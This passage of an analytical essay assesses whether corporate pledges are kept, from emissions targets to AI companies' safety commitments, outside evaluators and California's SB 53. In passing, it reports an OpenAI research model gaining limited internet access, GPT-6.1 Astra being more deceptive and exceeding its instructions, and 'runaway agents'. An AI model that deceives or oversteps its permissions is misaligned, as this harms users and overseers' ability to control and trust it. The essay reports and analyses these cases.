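Corporate emissions targets usually include a number that outsiders can check on a set date, which the Roundtable statement and Responsible Care both lacked. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, by Lu, Kim and Jiang, followed 1,041 companies that had promised specific emissions cuts by 2020. Companies report such targets to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data, but no authority enforces them.

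Of the companies, 633 (61 per cent) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8 per cent) reported missing them. The researchers could find no outcome for the other 320 (31 per cent). One of these was Finnair, Finland's national airline. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), Finnair did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when the year arrived. By then it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

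Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of the companies acknowledged falling short, and only 16 of those used plain words such as "missing". None issued a press release about it. The press covered three of the 88 failures, all at companies that had already admitted them, and none of the 320 disappearances.

Investors did not punish companies for missing their targets either. Share prices and trading volumes showed no significant reaction, and failure did not significantly harm companies' media coverage or environmental ratings, or affect shareholder proposals to their detriment. New targets, by contrast, attracted wide coverage and better environmental ratings. So a company could gain from announcing a target and lose almost nothing by missing it. The pledges were specific enough that breaking them could have hurt a company's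 reputation, but hardly anyone noticed when companies did.

The 61 per cent figure does not show how well pledges work, because there was no comparison group of companies without targets. Companies chose their own targets and could pick ones they expected to reach anyway. They also reported their own results, and many businesses emitted less in 2020 because the pandemic had reduced their activity. Some of the companies that did not report may have met their targets too, although a company with good news would normally want to share it.

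Tonello (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025, and warns that many of these targets are at risk.

### What makes a pledge hold

The table compares the three cases on four features that might make a pledge hold.

| | Business Roundtable statement | Responsible Care before 2002 | Emissions targets for 2020 |
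|---|---|---|---|
| Dated, checkable promise | No | No, companies set their own goals | Yes |
| Outside monitor | None | None, companies graded themselves | CDP collected reports, but nobody reliably followed up |
| Penalty | None | Expulsion, never used | None that researchers could detect |
| Cost of keeping it | Low, as companies read it | Up to each company | Varied with the target |
| Result | No improvement in legal record relative to peers | No faster cuts in pollution | 61 per cent reported success, 31 per cent vanished |

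A deadline and a numerical target seem to help, if only because researchers can then count the failures. Cost probably matters too. Dammann and Lawrence suggest that treating employees well conflicts less with profit than making costly emissions cuts does, which would explain why they found no improvement in environmental scores. Nobody can say how much each feature contributes, because there are only three cases and they differ in many other ways.

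None of the three had both an outside inspector and a real penalty. The American nuclear industry's programme, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, came closer. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the government's nuclear regulator its assessment of a member. The regulator then made its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. They give no figures on whether this made the industry safer, but a nuclear company had much more to fear from a bad assessment than a chemical company did.

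In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King concludes that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and have clear, impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties. If he is right, these programmes work mainly because companies fear what outsiders will do, and the wish to be consistent adds little. The best evidence against this is the emissions targets, which hundreds of companies reported meeting even though failure carried no visible penalty. But those companies may have set easy targets.

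A threat can also stop working once companies have made the pledge. Fear of regulation helped create Responsible Care, and membership then gave companies some protection from critics and lawsuits, because they could cite it as proof that they followed accepted practice. King and Lenox warned that companies might join to escape pressure and then reduce their efforts. Bebchuk and Tallarita suspect that the Roundtable's signatories also hoped to deflect regulation. Nuclear companies could not escape pressure this way, because the regulator could still close their plants after they joined.

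## Have AI companies kept their leaders' pledges?

AI companies have a mixed record of keeping their public promises. The promises they have kept mostly required little sacrifice or were things they had other reasons to do, and they have reworded or withdrawn several that became hard to keep. Outsiders can't measure this precisely because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

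### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

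*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest measurement of how the companies followed through. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoting the original text, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and no point if the documents were inadequate or the researchers could not find any. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers scored each of the 480 items separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole group settled the rest. The researchers ignored anything published after 2024.

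OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. The average was about 53 per cent. Apple came last with 13, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores.)

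These scores measure disclosure, and a company's private conduct could be better or worse. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to explain publicly how, and a detailed explanation might help a thief. Other scores are probably too generous. The average for watermarking was 92 per cent, but half the companies make no audio or images and so could hardly fail. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other actions undermined those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

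The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. Every company reported what its models can do, for example, but may have done so anyway because it is good advertising. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect self-selection, with the commitments already better suited to the first group's business. They recommend that companies report what they changed, perhaps six months after signing.

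### Three promises that became expensive

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research over four years. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to do this work. Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share.

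OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team into its wider research to help it meet its safety goals. That summer, after several US senators had asked about the promise, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. That can include far more than one team's alignment research. OpenAI did not publish figures that would let outsiders check either version of the promise. Even with a number and a time limit, the promise was hard to enforce because only OpenAI could see how much computing power it had and where it went. Commercial interest is the most likely explanation, since the team needed the same scarce chips as OpenAI's products. The episode contributed to Leike's move to Anthropic, though he had other disagreements with OpenAI's leaders too.

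In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google responded by publishing principles that ruled out AI for weapons. A month later its subsidiary DeepMind and DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. They promised not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which kill without a human making the decision.

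Google deleted the weapons exclusion from its AI principles in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google executive, co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. They described a global competition for leadership in AI, argued that democracies should lead in AI, and called on companies and governments to build AI that supports national security.

Hassabis's earlier stand did not keep him from defending Google's decision to drop its exclusion of weapons in general. He did not strictly break his word, because the pledge he had signed covered only autonomous weapons. If he felt any pressure to be consistent, he could satisfy it by keeping to the pledge's narrow terms. Suleyman had moved to Microsoft by then, so his signature no longer constrained Google. No law required the change, and no accident prompted it. Google cited geopolitics, and it also stood to gain government customers.

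Anthropic's case is the most relevant to the pledges of 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. This resembles Responsible Care, in which chemical companies also graded themselves.

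In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Time* also reported that the company would still consider a delay if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

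The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. The promise was easy to keep while the dangerous models were still hypothetical, and it had since become harder. Anthropic also withdrew the promise before it had publicly declared that the conditions for a pause were met. It can therefore say that it never broke the promise, but this did not help people who had relied on it.

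The damage to Anthropic's reputation came late and mostly from people who follow AI safety closely. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers gave the February change as one of their reasons. Within a week they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

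Investors seemed less troubled. Anthropic listed its shares that month, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) calls the debut record-breaking. The shares later fell briefly below their initial price of $83, but no evidence links the fall to the statement. Dropping the commitment did not prevent a very successful listing, though nobody knows what Anthropic would have been worth if it had kept it.

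### Anthropic since September 2026

Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators was specific enough for outsiders to track. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without the company's editorial control.

Anthropic acted quickly. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own interest in the technology's growth. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun to give employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR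 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, but that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

Anthropic has therefore largely kept the promise of access, but only part of the promise of editorial independence. The new terms are better than those of the earlier agreement under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That agreement gave Anthropic the right to veto publication, although the company removed nothing.

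On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the limits of outside review. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason serves both safety and Anthropic's commercial interest, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot tell which mattered more.

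METR's assessment was still useful because METR had seen both the public and private versions of an August report by Anthropic and could report how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, it conceded that the pace might well have more than doubled, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. However, METR's investigation ran from August to October, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so it began before Amodei's pledge and cannot be counted as a result of it.

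METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The finding does not show that Amodei broke a promise, since he had never said how fast was too fast and much of the work came before his essay. But there was no sign of a general slowdown later in the autumn either. On 20 November METR published another study of public models, titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* after its main finding.

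The acceleration also matters for the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as its quickest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The strength of an if-then commitment depends on the judgement of whether its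 condition has been met, and Anthropic makes that judgement first.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

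This delay is the best evidence that the September pledge changed what Anthropic did. No law required it, and it held up the company's most valuable work. But the delay also had a commercial benefit, because stolen weights would be a disaster for a newly listed company. The account comes from Amodei, though evaluators inside the company should be able to check whether the model was ready to train in November.

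Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model to research improvements to later models during the first 14 days after training it. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. An evaluator could check the 14-day limit. But Anthropic calls the promise an experiment, which makes it easy to drop, and 14 days is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that he should have said 85 instead of 50. The short wait looks like a compromise between keeping the pledge and keeping up with competitors.

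The pledge may have been a response to events. Three days before Amodei published his first essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Nolan reports that several current employees, including Evan Hubinger, supported him. The incidents with OpenAI's agents had also alarmed politicians by then. Amodei had warned about the pace of AI for years, so he may well have meant what he wrote, but staff anger and the fear of regulation would also have given him reason to write it.

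### OpenAI since September 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it did so because a research model had gained limited internet access. It has since removed live internet access from frontier training and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

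The incident explains the pause much better than Altman's endorsement of a slower pace eight days earlier. OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August, when there was no such endorsement to live up to. The company also resumed once it had dealt with the immediate problem, as one would expect from a response to an accident. The endorsement may have made the decision easier to defend to investors or staff.

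On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it.

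The test results are the most direct explanation for OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because customers do not want an agent that deceives them or uses their apps without permission. The sacrifice was limited, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*) and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Publicity plausibly influenced the decision too, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The decision came the day before the White House accord, when releasing a model with such results would have been especially embarrassing.

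Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November too. Neither release broke a pledge, because nobody had promised to stop launching models. But the two companies were still competing to offer the best model two months after their leaders agreed that AI should slow down.

Evidence on compliance with the accord is limited. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents METR's access as a step towards both Amodei's promise and the accord, so both pledges probably contributed. OpenAI now requires written safety arguments and a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and again before release. These requirements resemble the internal controls the accord calls for, but OpenAI also had its own incidents to respond to. By early December, there was little public evidence about the independent board committees or about what the other signatories had changed.

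### When a published framework becomes law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that companies may choose their own rules as long as they keep to them. He read the company's promise closely and compared it with what the company did, so he should have been the ideal critic to hold it to its word by putting its reputation at stake, but now he could also point to a law.

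In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers, which determine the safeguards. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no mention of the tiers in the documents released with the models.

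OpenAI replied that it is "confident" it complies with the law. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. Under the older policy, OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, so it had disclosed some bad news. But the Midas Project says the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's runaway agents had just demonstrated.

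This is an allegation, and a court might accept that OpenAI did the assessments in another form or did not have to publish the tiers. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of the valuation OpenAI was seeking that autumn. A lawsuit could hurt OpenAI more than the penalty by embarrassing it and forcing it to hand over documents, but only California's attorney general can sue under the law.

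Companies can also limit what the law covers. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the document it wrote for regulators, and Anthropic lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company could put the promises it can most easily keep in the legal document and its more ambitious ones in the voluntary policy. It may also rewrite the legal document if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Even so, a company that forgets or ignores its own framework now risks an investigation as well as bad publicity, unlike with the promises made in 2023.
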